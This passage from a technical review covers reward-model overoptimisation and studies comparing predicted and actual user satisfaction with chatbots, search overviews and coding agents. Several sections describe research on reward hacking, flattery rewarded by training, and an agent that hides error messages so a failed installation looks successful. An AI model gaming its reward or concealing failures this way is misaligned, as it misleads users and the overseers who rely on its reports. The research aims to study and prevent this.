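Here α reflects the early gain and β reflects the losses that build up later. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 drafts, then found that it held for up to 60,000.

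Larger proxies and more training data gave higher gold scores. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. The researchers attributed the eventual decline mostly to responses unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length long after extra length has stopped helping. According to their formula, periodically collecting new labels and retraining the proxy reduces this kind of loss but has no effect on random noise in the scores.

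The experiment concerns only the prediction gap. It treated the gold model's score as the truth, so a response that people like but that harms them would have counted as a success. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work.

Training on preferences without a separate reward model doesn't remove the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found similar curves for methods that do this, using GPT-4's verdicts as the gold standard, and the reinforcement learning formula fitted them too. DRIFT uses one of these methods, direct preference optimization.

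Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far a developer can safely optimise with a given amount of preference data. They proved that, when true rewards follow a bell curve, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log *M*, *K*)

where *M* is the number of comparisons in the training data and *K* is the permitted KL divergence. Allowing *K* to grow much beyond log *M* therefore brings no further gain and risks a decline. The logarithm makes data a slow remedy. If every comparison is relevant to the prompt, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises their upper bound on the gain by only about 37%.

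They tested the dependence on *M* with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The square root of log *M* explained 97–99% of the variation in the peak gain with noise-free labels and about 95–96% with noisy ones. For the smallest proxy, log *M* without the square root fitted about equally well. They compare the process to picking from a series of draws from a bell curve with noisy information about which is larger, which is close to the selection model at the start of this section.

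The rise and fall is common but not inevitable. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under general conditions, true reward either moves in one direction or changes direction once as optimisation increases. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a score that is too high by the same amount for every response, which does no harm. The size of a score's errors matters less than whether they favour particular kinds of response.

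### Why averages agree when single responses do not

A simple calculation shows how far averaging can raise a model-level correlation. Suppose that several models differ in true quality with a standard deviation of 0.1. Each single score and each user reaction reflects the model's quality plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. The correlation across single responses is

0.1² / (0.1² + 1) ≈ 0.01

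Averaging over *N* responses from each model divides the variance of the noise by *N*, so the correlation between the models' averages is

0.1² / (0.1² + 1/*N*)

This is 0.5 for 100 responses per model and 0.99 for 10,000. The score then ranks the models almost perfectly but contains no information about which of a model's responses a user will prefer, so best-of-n selection with it would gain nothing. Meta's model-level correlation of 0.95 is therefore compatible with a very low per-response correlation, though it doesn't imply one.

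Averaging a score over many responses cancels out only independent errors. If the score overrates bulleted layouts and one version of the model always writes in bullets, that version's average will be too high however many responses the developer collects.

### When training changes what the score measures

Training a new version on the score may not make that version better, even if the score agrees closely with quality across existing versions. Those versions may differ mainly in quality, while training can change anything that raises the score.

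The flattery model can show this with *b* = 1 and *c* = 1.5, the harmful case. Suppose that, across versions, average quality has a standard deviation of 0.1 and average flattery has a standard deviation of 0.02. Average score and average benefit then correlate at 0.88 across versions. But among the drafts of any single version, flattery varies as much as quality does, so best-of-16 selection on the score would still lower benefit by 0.62. Training that favours the same drafts would also push benefit down.

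*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking as optimising a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some ordinary starting behaviour, and ending up with a lower true reward than at the start. In one of the paper's simulations, a few self-driving cars were meant to shorten everyone's journey, and were trained to maximise average speed as a proxy. Among human drivers, higher speeds went with shorter journeys. The cars learned to block the slip roads, which kept the motorway fast but left other drivers waiting to join it.

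They also trained a language model, using a large reward model's score as the true reward and a smaller one's as the proxy. When nothing kept the model close to its starting point, the true reward fell from 16.4 to 9.2. With the usual KL penalty it rose only slightly, to 16.8, and with a stricter penalty based on chi-squared divergence, which punishes unusual responses more heavily, it rose to 16.9.

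The stricter penalty comes from a guarantee. Measured in standard deviations,

true gain ≥ (1/*r*) × [proxy gain − √((1 − *r*²) χ²)]

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence from the original model. For best-of-n with a score that has no ties, χ² is *n*²/(2*n* − 1) − 1. At *r* = 0.35, the formula guarantees a gain of about 0.07 with two drafts and nothing with four. At *r* = 0.9, it still guarantees about 0.66 with 16 drafts. These are worst cases, and the bell-curve model predicts much larger gains. They show how little a modest correlation can promise without further assumptions about the score's errors.

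The correlation between score and true value can also fall during optimisation without any harm to users. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) describes bell-curve cases where the correlation among top-scoring items shrinks towards zero while their true value keeps rising. Users of live products see only responses that have already been selected, so a low correlation in that data doesn't mean that the score failed to pick good drafts. If *r* is 0.35 among all the drafts for a prompt, it will be about 0.20 among the winners of best-of-16 selection, because their scores are so similar.

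### Raters who see only part of what happened

The flattery model assumes that users reward something harmful. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows how this can happen even if raters reward what they believe is good for them. The raters see only part of what the AI system did, form a belief about the rest, and prefer whichever result they believe is better. Training that ignores this partial view teaches the system to maximise how good its behaviour looks to the rater.

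In one of their examples, an AI agent installs software for a user, who sees only a log. The agent can add a command that hides error messages. If the installation fails, the log contains no errors, and the user can't tell whether the agent hid a failure or never tried. A user who isn't suspicious enough will prefer this log to one that shows the error, so training will favour hiding errors.

The general result follows from an identity. For any way of behaving, call the average true value *J* and the average value as raters see it *J*ₒ. Then

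*J*ₒ = *J* + overestimation − underestimation

where the last two terms are the average amounts by which raters think too well or too badly of what happened. Now compare the behaviour that looks best with the behaviour that is best, assuming that they are different. The one that looks best has a higher *J*ₒ and a lower *J*, so it must involve more overestimation, less underestimation, or both. Lang and colleagues call the extra overestimation *deceptive inflation*. They call it *overjustification* when the system reduces underestimation at a cost to the true result, as when an agent fills the log with details the user didn't want in order to prove that it did the work.

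The proof assumes unlimited feedback and training that finds the optimum. It also assumes that what raters see depends on events and not directly on what the AI system tells them. That last assumption is generous, because a chatbot can describe its own work in flattering terms.

Training may be able to account for what raters can't see. In small simulations, Lang and colleagues gave the learning method a correct description of the raters' beliefs, and it found the best behaviour in three of four cases where ordinary training had not. In general, though, raters' choices may fit several goals, and more ratings of the same kind cannot show which is right. There is also no exact description of real users' beliefs to give the method.

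The tenant in the invented example can read all of Draft A but can't know how things will turn out, so her five-star rating reflects a prediction that the draft itself influenced. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes collecting ratings only after the rater has seen an outcome, which a language model can simulate. The simulation may be inaccurate, but if it doesn't depend on what the AI system told the user, the system can't raise its rating by making false promises. In the paper's simulated shopping conversations, training on immediate ratings raised satisfaction while users' actual results got steadily worse. Training on ratings given after a simulated outcome improved both.

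### What has to be measured

In theory, whether maximising a score helps users depends on quantities that developers have to estimate from data. They can estimate *r* among drafts for one prompt by having users or judges rate several of them, if ratings are what they want to predict. They can estimate *b* by adding praise to a response without changing its content and measuring how much the score rises. To estimate *c*, they have to compare what happened to people who received the flattering version with what happened to similar people who didn't.

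Both *b* and *c* surely vary with the request. Praise does little damage in a reply about a birthday poem, but much more in a reply to someone deciding whether to stop paying rent. The product *bc* could average well below 1 across all conversations and still be above 1 for legal, medical or personal advice. Quality and flattery may not be independent, since a little warmth can make a user more willing to read a correction.

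## Studies comparing predicted satisfaction with users' own ratings

Three studies from 2026 measured the prediction gap for AI overviews in a search engine, for conversations about planning, and for a coding agent. In all three, users rated responses on a five-point scale.

| Product | Ratings | *r* for general-purpose LLM judges | *r* for the best predictor | What the best predictor also used |
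|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI overviews | 6,589 from about 5,400 users | 0.34 to 0.37 | 0.46 | Behaviour after the response, and training on users' ratings |
| Planning conversations | 6,474 from 90 users | 0.13 to 0.21 | 0.36 | The same user's earlier conversations and ratings |
| Coding agent | 1,747 from about 1,000 users | 0.14 to 0.23 | 0.29 | Training on users' ratings |

Individual ratings are hard to predict. Even at *r* = 0.46, a score accounts for only about a fifth of the variance in users' ratings (0.46² ≈ 0.21). Each user also rated only the response they received, so these figures don't measure the correlation between scores and ratings across several drafts for the same prompt, which best-of-n selection depends on. That correlation is probably lower, as it was for every judge Landesberg tested.

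### Judging the response on its own

Wang, Shi and colleagues' study of AI overviews, published in November 2026, has the most raters. A search engine showed users a pop-up questionnaire below its overviews asking how satisfied they were. The researchers trained predictors on 5,271 of the rated queries and tested every method on the other 1,318.

The LLM judge, a 2025 model called DeepSeek-V3.2, received only the query and the overview. The wording of the prompt made little difference. Simply asking for a satisfaction rating gave *r* = 0.35. Asking the model to reason first gave 0.34, as did asking it to write a rubric for the query first. A prompt that combined reasoning with a form to fill in gave the best result, 0.37. On average, the judge's ratings were about 1.4 points away from the users' own on a 1-to-5 scale.

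Search companies also grade overviews automatically for quality, without trying to predict satisfaction. Measures of whether an overview answered the query correlated with users' ratings at 0.23 to 0.32. Measures of *groundedness*, meaning whether the sources support the overview's claims, correlated at only 0.03 to 0.08.

One explanation is that few users check the sources, so unsupported statements don't bother them. But language models produce the groundedness measures, and noise in those measures would also lower the correlation. If a measure correlates at 0.3 with actual groundedness and its errors are unrelated to satisfaction, an observed correlation of 0.03 corresponds to a true one of 0.03/0.3 = 0.1. If nearly all the overviews were well grounded, there may also have been little variation to detect. In a separate laboratory study with 31 participants and 554 queries, the correlations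 for the same kinds of measure were 0.04 to 0.14.

Even the corrected figures are small. A predictor trained on ratings like these would learn little about unsupported claims and might well give a high score to Draft A's advice to stop paying rent.

### What the user does next

The researchers' own method, STaRS, also uses clicks and other later behaviour. When they gave DeepSeek-V3.2 the same prompt with and without this behaviour, the correlation was 0.41 with it and 0.35 without it.

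Without the overview, the model still reached 0.36 using only the query, the user's behaviour and the pages the user looked at. On this search engine, then, the user's behaviour was about as informative as the text the user was rating. In the laboratory study, by contrast, leaving out the overview cut the correlation from 0.41 to 0.17.

Training on users' ratings helped more than data on their behaviour did. STaRS uses Qwen3-8B, a small model from 2025, which scored 0.27 before this training and 0.46 after it. Much simpler methods came fairly close. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, scored 0.41 using a language model's grade for the overview and counts and durations of the same behaviour.

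Predicting a rating is easier than explaining it. Users also ticked reasons for their ratings, and STaRS's interpretations of their behaviour matched at least one of those reasons in only half of the test cases. In one case, a user looked up layouts for conference posters, viewed the overview for 43 seconds, and then searched for two-column posters and colour schemes. A less-trained version of the predictor inferred from the second search that the overview had missed what the user wanted, but the user's complaint was that the overview was too long. Revising it to fix the inferred problem might have made it even longer.

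Chatbots receive the user's next message, though they don't record clicks on search results. In November 2026, Saito and colleagues used 107 English conversations in which people had marked the ChatGPT responses that dissatisfied them. Of the 824 user messages in these conversations, 17.8% followed such a response. The researchers scored each detector of these messages by its average precision as it flagged more messages, so random guessing would score about 17.8%.

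GPT-5.1, from late 2025, scored 20.3% when it read only the chatbot's response, 25.9% when it read only the user's next message, and 19.9% when it read both. The researchers suggest that the model mistook ordinary changes of subject for dissatisfaction. A far smaller model trained on the same data scored 32.0% from the response and 33.1% from the message, so the message was hardly more informative for that model. Each test set contained only about 45 messages from dissatisfied users, and scores varied by several points between random splits.

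Many of the messages are too short to interpret alone. One dissatisfied user wrote just "SHORTER". Another, who had already asked for ten more ideas, wrote "5 more". A method that detects unusual messages scored 20.0% on single messages and 32.8% when also given the user's previous message. This advantage disappeared in small samples of Polish and Japanese conversations, where including the chatbot's response generally gave the best results.

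A system that scores a draft before it is sent can't use the user's reply, but this may not always make its predictions much worse. In 2025, researchers in human–robot interaction used seven-minute conversations between 25 older adults and a companion robot, and had a language model predict how much the person would enjoy each thing the robot was about to say. The model did as well without the person's reply as with it. Its predictions also correlated better with the participants' own reports than expert annotators' ratings did. With only 25 people, however, the researchers could easily have missed a moderate benefit from the replies. They also measured enjoyment of a conversation, which is different from whether someone got a usable answer.

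### How each user rates

People differ in what they want from a response and in how generously they rate. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, May 2026) tested whether a judge predicts satisfaction better when it has the user's history. The benchmark, PersTurnBench, uses Chinese conversations in which paid participants, many of them students, planned recipes, gifts, trips or courses of study. After each conversation, participants rated every response and chose a reason for any rating of 3 or below.

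All the LLM judges in the main comparison used Qwen3-8B. A judge with no examples and no information about the user scored *r* = 0.19. Showing it a few examples made no difference, and a detailed rubric raised the figure only to 0.21. A judge using the SPUR method, which learns a rubric from conversations with satisfied and dissatisfied users, scored 0.13.

The personalised judge reached 0.36. It works in three steps.

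1. **Building a memory.** The model reads the user's rated conversations from the other kinds of task. To judge a gift conversation, for example, it uses the user's recipe, travel and study conversations. It compares responses that the user rated 3 and 4, to infer what makes a response acceptable to this person, and then compares the 4s with the 5s. The memory also contains the user's average rating, preferred format and particular requirements.
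2. **Judging.** For each new response, the model first decides whether it meets this user's standard for a 4. If so, the model decides whether it also meets the standard for a 5. If not, the model chooses between 1, 2 and 3.
3. **Calibration.** The researchers adjust the scores so that they are spread out like the user's past ratings.

For the last step, they rank the *n* new responses by their raw scores. A response with *k* others below it receives the score

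*F*⁻¹((*k* + 0.5)/*n*)

where *F*⁻¹ gives the rating found at that point in the user's past ratings, in order from lowest to highest. Suppose that a user's past ratings were 10% threes, 40% fours and 50% fives. Of 20 new responses, the lowest two would get a 3, the next eight a 4 and the top ten a 5. This corrects a judge that is too harsh or too generous for a given user, but it doesn't change which of that user's responses rank higher.

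Much of the improvement may come from knowing users' rating habits. A method that copied the user's ratings of the most similar past responses, without judging the new response, reached an *r* of 0.33. In a test on 20 of the users, shifting each user's predicted scores to match that user's past average raised *r* from 0.30 to 0.35.

If differences between users' averages make up 11% of the variance in ratings, a predictor that uses only each user's average, with no information about the responses, will reach a correlation of √0.11 ≈ 0.33 with the ratings. An operator could use such a predictor to find out which users are hard to please, but not to improve a response.

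The memory did help to find responses that users disliked. On this task the personalised judge had an F1 score of 0.37, compared with 0.17 for the judge without examples and 0.24 for copying past ratings. About 16% of the ratings in the full collection were 3 or below, so a program that flagged every response as disliked would have an F1 of about 0.27. Several of the general-purpose judges scored no higher than that. The personalised judge scored higher but probably still missed more than half of the disliked responses, because calibration makes it flag about as many responses as the user disliked in the past.

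Newer models improve the predictions somewhat. In the 20-user test, the same method reached 0.34 with Qwen3-8B and 0.42 with GPT-5.4-mini. Models stronger than any in these studies are now available and may do better still.

Memories from a user's other conversations can also mislead the judge. In one case, it marked down a response about an anniversary gift for failing to meet requirements about travel and language learning that came from those conversations.

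The researchers then used their judge to compare seven newer models. Each model wrote responses at the same 300 points in past conversations, and the judge predicted how the original user would have rated them. Average predicted ratings ranged from 4.4 to 4.8. No users saw these responses, so it is unknown whether they would rank the models in the same order. The researchers recommend the benchmark for screening models before a study with real users.

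### Sessions with a coding agent

Work with a coding agent is harder to judge, because one session can contain dozens of messages, commands and errors. *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (Chen, Malhotra and colleagues, 2026) studies OpenHands, an open-source agent that writes and runs code. Each time the agent stopped, users saw a prompt to rate it from one to five stars. The study covers more than 36,000 sessions with 15,000 users, who rated about 5% of the sessions.

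Three models from 2025 read complete sessions, including everything the user wrote, and predicted the users' ratings. Their predictions correlated only weakly with the actual ratings (*r* = 0.23 for Claude 4, 0.22 for OpenAI's o3 and 0.14 for Gemini 2.5 Pro). They were also poorly calibrated. All three models predicted lower ratings than the users gave, which averaged 4.07 stars, and o3 hardly ever predicted five stars. The models' average errors were between 1.7 and 2.1 stars.

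The researchers' own predictors used 15 features of each session, most of which GPT-5-mini identified. These include the number of user messages, whether the messages sounded positive or negative, the type of task, and failures such as skipping tests or misunderstanding the request. A random forest trained on these features reached 0.29, with an average error of one star.

The forest also used the agent's actions in Git, the system in which programmers store their code. Pushing code, or sending it to the project's shared repository, suggests that the user found it worth keeping. Sessions with a push had higher ratings, but the correlation was only 0.117. If about half of the sessions included a push, their average rating was roughly a quarter of a standard deviation higher than that of the other sessions. Pushed code may still be faulty, and a user may be satisfied with an explanation that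 required no code, so neither measure can replace the other.

When the researchers inspected 20 sessions with low ratings, they found problems such as repeated errors, failed tests and missing software. The users grew more frustrated as they tried to fix them. Low ratings were therefore often a reaction to real problems.

### Using weak predictions to compare versions

A weak predictor can still be useful for estimating an average. Chen and colleagues call their method PULSE, and its purpose is to compare versions of the agent in A/B tests when few users leave ratings. It relies on *prediction-powered inference*, a statistical method that combines a small number of real ratings with predictions for everyone else. The estimated average rating for one version is

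mean of *Y* over rated sessions + λ × (mean of *f* over unrated sessions − mean of *f* over rated sessions)

Here *Y* is the user's rating and *f* is the predicted rating. Suppose users gave the rated sessions an average of 4.1 stars, and the model predicts an average of 4.0 for those sessions and 3.9 for the unrated ones. The rated sessions were probably slightly better than usual, so the estimate should be lower than 4.1. With λ = 0.5, it is 4.1 + 0.5 × (3.9 − 4.0) = 4.05.

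Errors that affect all predictions equally cancel out. If the model predicts every rating one star too low, both of its averages fall by a star and the difference between them stays the same. The data also determine λ, which is close to zero when predictions and ratings are unrelated. The estimate is then close to the average of the real ratings.

Chen and colleagues report that the method made confidence intervals 39.5% narrower on average over four comparisons. One of these compared the same agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and on Claude Sonnet 4. The 95% confidence interval for the change in satisfaction ran from −4.0% to 11.8% with users' ratings alone, but adding the predictions narrowed it to 2.0% to 8.1%, which excludes zero.

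This is much more than a correlation of 0.29 should allow. With the best λ and far more unrated sessions than rated ones, the width of the interval shrinks to

√(1 − *r*²)

times its original width. At *r* = 0.29, the interval becomes about 4% narrower. A reduction of 40% would require a correlation of about 0.8.

The study's other predictors suggest a possible explanation. Logistic regression, which had a correlation of 0.24, narrowed the intervals by 3% to 5.5%, about as much as the formula predicts. The random forest's correlation was only slightly higher, but it narrowed them by 5.5% to 65%. A random forest can fit the ratings it was trained on almost exactly. If those included the ratings used in these comparisons, its predictions would be far more accurate for the rated sessions than for the others, which would make the intervals too narrow. The paper doesn't report whether they did.

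Until that is clear, 4% is the safer figure. With a reduction of that size, the interval for the two Claude models would still include zero. The interval for showing users the agent's plan, another change that the researchers found to be an improvement, would also include zero.

Users rated the agent lower when it ran on GPT-5 than when it ran on Claude Sonnet 4, even in the analysis that used only their own ratings and no predictions. According to the paper, GPT-5 scored higher on six of seven coding benchmarks. But code was pushed in only 45% of the rated GPT-5 sessions, compared with 61% for Claude, so in this comparison the users' ratings were consistent with their use of the code but not with the benchmarks.

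### Averages for whole models

*Putting HUMANS first* (Gan, Held and Yang, 2026) compared benchmark scores with users' ratings of voice assistants. It tested seven systems that used models from 2024 and 2025. Each of 776 people in the United States talked for ten minutes with one of the systems, assigned at random. Some chatted freely, while others had a goal or used the assistant for tasks such as booking a flight. All participants then rated their conversation on a six-point scale.

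The predictor here was each system's score on a benchmark of about 16,000 test items, which involved no users. Across the seven systems, this score correlated with average satisfaction at 0.85. With so few systems, the estimate is imprecise: a standard 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 0.3 to 0.98. Two systems had the same benchmark score, 0.575, but their average satisfaction ratings were 4.98 and 4.21.

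The benchmark score's correlation with user ratings is 0.85 across systems but only about 0.31 across single conversations, as estimated roughly from the published averages and standard errors. Differences between the systems make up only about 13% of the variance in single ratings, so a score that is the same for every conversation with a system can correlate with single ratings at no more than √0.13 ≈ 0.36. Multiplying this limit by 0.85 gives about 0.31.

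The researchers also fitted a weight to each test item to predict satisfaction more closely. With the best 100 items, the predictions correlated with average ratings at 0.98. For each test, they fitted the weights to six systems and predicted the seventh, but they calculated the correlation across all seven, which they acknowledge inflates the result. The result supports their conclusion that some items predict satisfaction better than others, but it doesn't show that 100 items can nearly replace a user study.

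Users' comments suggest that the benchmarks leave out common causes of dissatisfaction. In 57% of the dissatisfied cases, people complained of a robotic voice, stilted conversation or excessive length. Fewer than 9% complained of poor speech recognition, which benchmarks test heavily.

### Who chooses to rate

Users who volunteer a rating may differ from those who don't. Suppose 800 of 1,000 answers satisfy the user, 1% of satisfied users leave a rating, and 10% of dissatisfied users do. The operator receives 8 positive ratings and 20 negative ones, so 71% of the ratings are negative even though only 20% of the answers left the user dissatisfied. Collecting more ratings won't correct this.

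Zhao, Patterson and colleagues report in *From Metrics to Meaning* that users rated about 3% of an Amazon chatbot's roughly 8,000 answers over two months, and 85% of those ratings were negative. But Lin and colleagues found that people used the thumbs button on Bing Copilot more for praise, and OpenHands users also gave mostly high ratings. The direction of the bias seems to depend on the product, so a correction that works for one may make the bias worse in another.

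Zhao, Patterson and colleagues tried to correct for the bias with a predicted score. They used the rated answers to learn how users' ratings depend on six automatic measures of quality, such as groundedness and how fully an answer covers the question. Then they predicted ratings for a much larger set of answers, most of which nobody had rated. After an update to the chatbot, satisfaction rose by 0.16 according to the real ratings but fell by 0.06 according to the predicted ones. Both changes were statistically significant.

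The researchers trust the prediction more because it covers users who stayed silent. That is plausible, but the method learned what users like from the same small group of volunteers, so its predictions for silent users will be wrong if those users care about different things. The comparison also wasn't randomised. It compared February with March, and the number of questions more than quadrupled between the two months, so the mix of users may have changed.

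Chen and colleagues checked how much users who left ratings differed from other users. Rated sessions contained noticeably more messages, but differences in the other features were small, which is reassuring about anything those features capture. Prediction-powered inference adjusts for such differences, but it assumes that the predictor's errors are the same on average for rated and unrated sessions. If two sessions match on all 15 features and only the happier user leaves a rating, the estimate will be too high.

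The planning and voice studies avoided the problem by paying participants to rate every response or conversation, but paid participants have less at stake. For example, someone who plans an imaginary trip never finds out whether the hotel had a room. The search engine's pop-up reached people with real questions but collected ratings only from those willing to answer.

### Skewed and inconsistent ratings

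Most ratings are high. In the planning conversations, they averaged 4.23 out of 5, and 84% were 4 or 5. As with the labels in the UGRO study, this makes accuracy a poor measure of the predictions. The skew also makes correlations harder to achieve, because much of the variation depends on whether a pleased user clicks the fourth star or the fifth, which may have little to do with the response.

Users' own inconsistency limits how well any predictor can match their ratings. Suppose a rating consists of a stable opinion plus noise, such as the user's mood or haste. If the same users rated the same responses twice and the two sets of ratings correlated at *R*, even a perfect prediction of the stable opinion would correlate with a single rating at only √*R*. With *R* = 0.6, the limit is 0.77. STaRS's correlation of 0.46 with users' ratings would then correspond to a correlation of 0.46/0.77 ≈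 0.60 with their stable opinions. By the formula for bell curves in the first section, the top-scoring half of responses would contain 70% of the responses users really preferred, instead of 65%.

The value of 0.6 is invented, since none of these studies had users rate the same response twice. Saito and colleagues note that very similar messages in their data followed a disliked response in some cases and an acceptable one in others. Those messages may come from different people, so they show that wording is an unreliable sign of dissatisfaction, but not that individual users are inconsistent. In the voice study, participants rated response quality and their overall satisfaction at the same sitting, and the two ratings correlated at 0.77. Even a model that predicted users' opinion of response quality perfectly would fall well short of predicting their satisfaction.

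Noise of this kind can't account for the whole prediction gap. Within each study, some methods predicted the same ratings much better than others, so the weaker methods were not close to the limit set by noise. Researchers would need to ask some users to rate the same response again a few days later to find out how much the better methods could still improve.

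## Tests of models judging their own answers and standing in for users

A system that revises its drafts before sending them has to find their faults without the user's help. It can't find faults that depend on facts only the user knows, as when someone asks for a pasta recipe and only later mentions being vegan. Other faults, such as a wrong date or a missing step, are in the draft itself, where a model could find them. Two groups of researchers disagree about how much users' complaints add to what a model can find alone. Much of the disagreement is about whether LLM judges can recognise a corrected answer.

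### Do complaints help?

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, took responses that users had complained about from two collections of real conversations, WildChat and LMSYS. GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model than most of those in the conversations, wrote two replacements for each response, one using the user's complaint and one using only the original request.

A reward model then compared the two replacements. In the LMSYS data, it rated the one informed by the complaint higher in only 19% of cases when given just the request. When it was also given the complaint, the figure rose to 48%, still no better than chance.

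The researchers also trained two 7-billion-parameter models on 20,000 replacements of each kind. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions, models trained on replacements informed by complaints scored higher than those trained on the others in three of four comparisons and the same in the fourth. On WildBench, which has longer and harder questions, they scored lower in all four. In the worst case, a model scored 31.8 after training on replacements informed by complaints and 51.7 after training on the others.

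Liu and colleagues suggest that learning from complaints teaches a model to guess at unstated wishes, which is harmful when a request is already precise. They also found that praise can mislead, since some users praised a chatbot for complying with requests it should have refused.

Some of the noise probably came from the automatic feedback detector. When the researchers tested it on conversations they had labelled by hand, it found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none. A model trained on its output would therefore learn from many ordinary messages mislabelled as complaints.

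### Repairing damaged answers

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) reply in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that complaints do help and that LLM judges overlook the improvement. They damaged good answers so that they would know exactly what a good revision had to fix. The answers were written by OpenAI's o3 model in response to 500 hard questions about subjects such as programming, mathematics and logic.

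1. **Damage.** Gemini 3 Flash made four versions of each answer, each with a different kind of error. It swapped a cause with its effect, left out a crucial detail, replaced a name or number, or reversed a piece of logic. In one example, a command to delete inactive accounts from a database becomes a command to delete every account.
2. **Complaint.** The same model wrote a short, casual message from a user, explaining how to fix the error.
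3. **Revision.** Gemini 3 Flash and a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, each revised the damaged answer twice, once with the complaint and once without it.
4. **Check.** A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, read the complaint and decided whether each revision had fixed the error.
5. **Comparison.** Gemini 3.1 Pro also compared the two revisions without seeing the complaint, and either chose the better one or declared a tie.

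The researchers then applied the last three steps to 1,000 real complaints from public collections of conversations. They left out about half of the total because those complaints reflected one user's preferences, like the vegan's.

| Source of errors | Model that revised | Fixed without complaint | Fixed with complaint | Judge chose the only fixed revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate damage | Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% | 95.6% | 54.6% of 205 cases |
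| Deliberate damage | Qwen3-8B | 42.7% | 77.9% | 80.9% of 574 cases |
| Real conversations | Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% | 34% of 215 cases |
| Real conversations | Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% | 54% of 274 cases |

The last column covers only cases where the revision with the complaint fixed the error and the other revision didn't, so a good judge should always choose the revision with the complaint. The paper is inconsistent about Qwen3-8B's results on damaged answers. The figures in the table here match the paper's text, but the paper's tables give 49.2% and 80.8%, which match the breakdown by type of error. The complaint helped considerably by either set of figures.

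Across the real complaints, the judge preferred the revision written without the complaint in more than half of cases and the one written with it in about a third. A developer who relied on this judge would conclude that using users' complaints makes revisions worse.

The evidence from real conversations is weak, however, because it depends on the check in step 4. The researchers measured the checker's agreement with humans using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.81 for the damaged answers but only 0.24 for the real complaints. With real complaints, the checker also counts a revision as fixed if it does what the user asked. If the tenant in the invented example insisted that she could stop paying rent, a revision that gave in to her would count as fixed, even though a judge would be right to prefer the other revision.

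The damaged answers provide better evidence, though checking errors could still make the judge look worse than it is. If the checker wrongly failed 3% of successful revisions, both revisions would really be correct in about 50 of Gemini 3 Flash's 205 cases, because that model usually succeeded without the complaint. The same would be true of only about 25 of Qwen3-8B's 574 cases. Without these cases, the judge's accuracy would be roughly 64% for Gemini 3 Flash's revisions and 83% for Qwen3-8B's. It would still miss more than a third of the corrections that Gemini 3 Flash could make only with the user's help.

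The results from Liu and colleagues fit part of this reply, because their reward model favoured the informed replacements far more often when it was given the complaint. But Don-Yehiya and colleagues did not train any models on feedback, so they haven't shown that a faulty judge explains the large drops on WildBench. DRIFT, which also trains on complaints, raised WildBench scores. Complaints clearly contain information that helps to repair the original response, but their effect on a model's later responses seems to depend on how the training uses them.

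### Errors that a model cannot fix

Don-Yehiya and colleagues suspected that a model judges worst on problems it cannot solve itself. To test this, they asked Gemini 3 Flash to judge pairs of revisions by Qwen3-8B in which only the revision made with the complaint had fixed the error. They split the pairs by whether Gemini 3 Flash could fix the same error without a complaint.

Gemini 3 Flash chose the correct revision in 87.7% of cases where it had fixed the error without the complaint, but in only 72.2% of cases where it had needed the complaint. The revisions it chose between were Qwen3-8B's. Its own revisions couldn't be used to test cases where it succeeded both with and without the complaint, because both revisions would be correct.

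This limits what a system can achieve by checking its own work. Of 1,000 damaged answers like these, Gemini 3 Flash would repair about 863 without any feedback, leaving about 137 that still contain the error. A second check most needs to catch these remaining errors, but the model's judgement is least reliable on answers of this kind. A high self-assessed score after revision is therefore a less reliable sign of whether errors remain than the model's accuracy in judging ordinary answers would suggest.

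Errors that Gemini 3 Flash couldn't fix may be hard for any judge to see, so the 15.5-point difference doesn't prove that a model has blind spots of its own. On the errors that Gemini 3 Flash had missed, the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the correct revision in 54.6% of cases, compared with 54.4% when Gemini 3 Flash judged its own revisions. The two models are related, so they may miss the same errors. But for Qwen3-8B's revisions, a stronger judge from another family reached 80.8% accuracy, compared with 67.6% when Qwen3-8B judged itself.

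The judge sometimes fails even when it has the relevant knowledge. When it compared the original answers with the damaged ones, it chose the original in 97% to 99% of cases, depending on the type of error. Gemini 3 Flash could fix about a tenth of the errors only with a complaint, so the judge must have recognised most of those too. But the error stood out in these comparisons because the two answers were otherwise nearly identical. When the judge compares two separate revisions, it can easily overlook one wrong condition among the many changes of layout and wording.

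A further test supports this explanation. The researchers took revisions that still contained the error and had Gemini 3 Flash revise them again, with and without the complaint. In 123 cases, only the version made with the complaint fixed the error, but the judge preferred it just 34.2% of the time. Revisions made without the complaint had proportionally more changes to tone, length and formatting, which the judge apparently rewarded.

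Vague complaints also help. Telling Qwen3-8B only that something was wrong raised its fix rate by about 10 percentage points, compared with about 32 when the complaint explained the solution. For Gemini 3 Flash, the gains were about 3 and 9 points. Complaints therefore help partly by making the model recheck an answer it would otherwise have kept.

The simulated complaints are probably a best case for user feedback, because the model that wrote them had also created the errors and had their exact locations. Real users miss many errors. Even the researchers' own annotators had trouble comparing long technical answers in enough detail, so the researchers could not have people check the judge's choices between revisions.

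### Do models favour their own answers?

*Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to rate its own output more highly than it deserves. Early studies often measured how frequently a model chose its own answer over another model's, which could make a good model look biased. As *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out, a model that always writes better answers than another model should always prefer its own.

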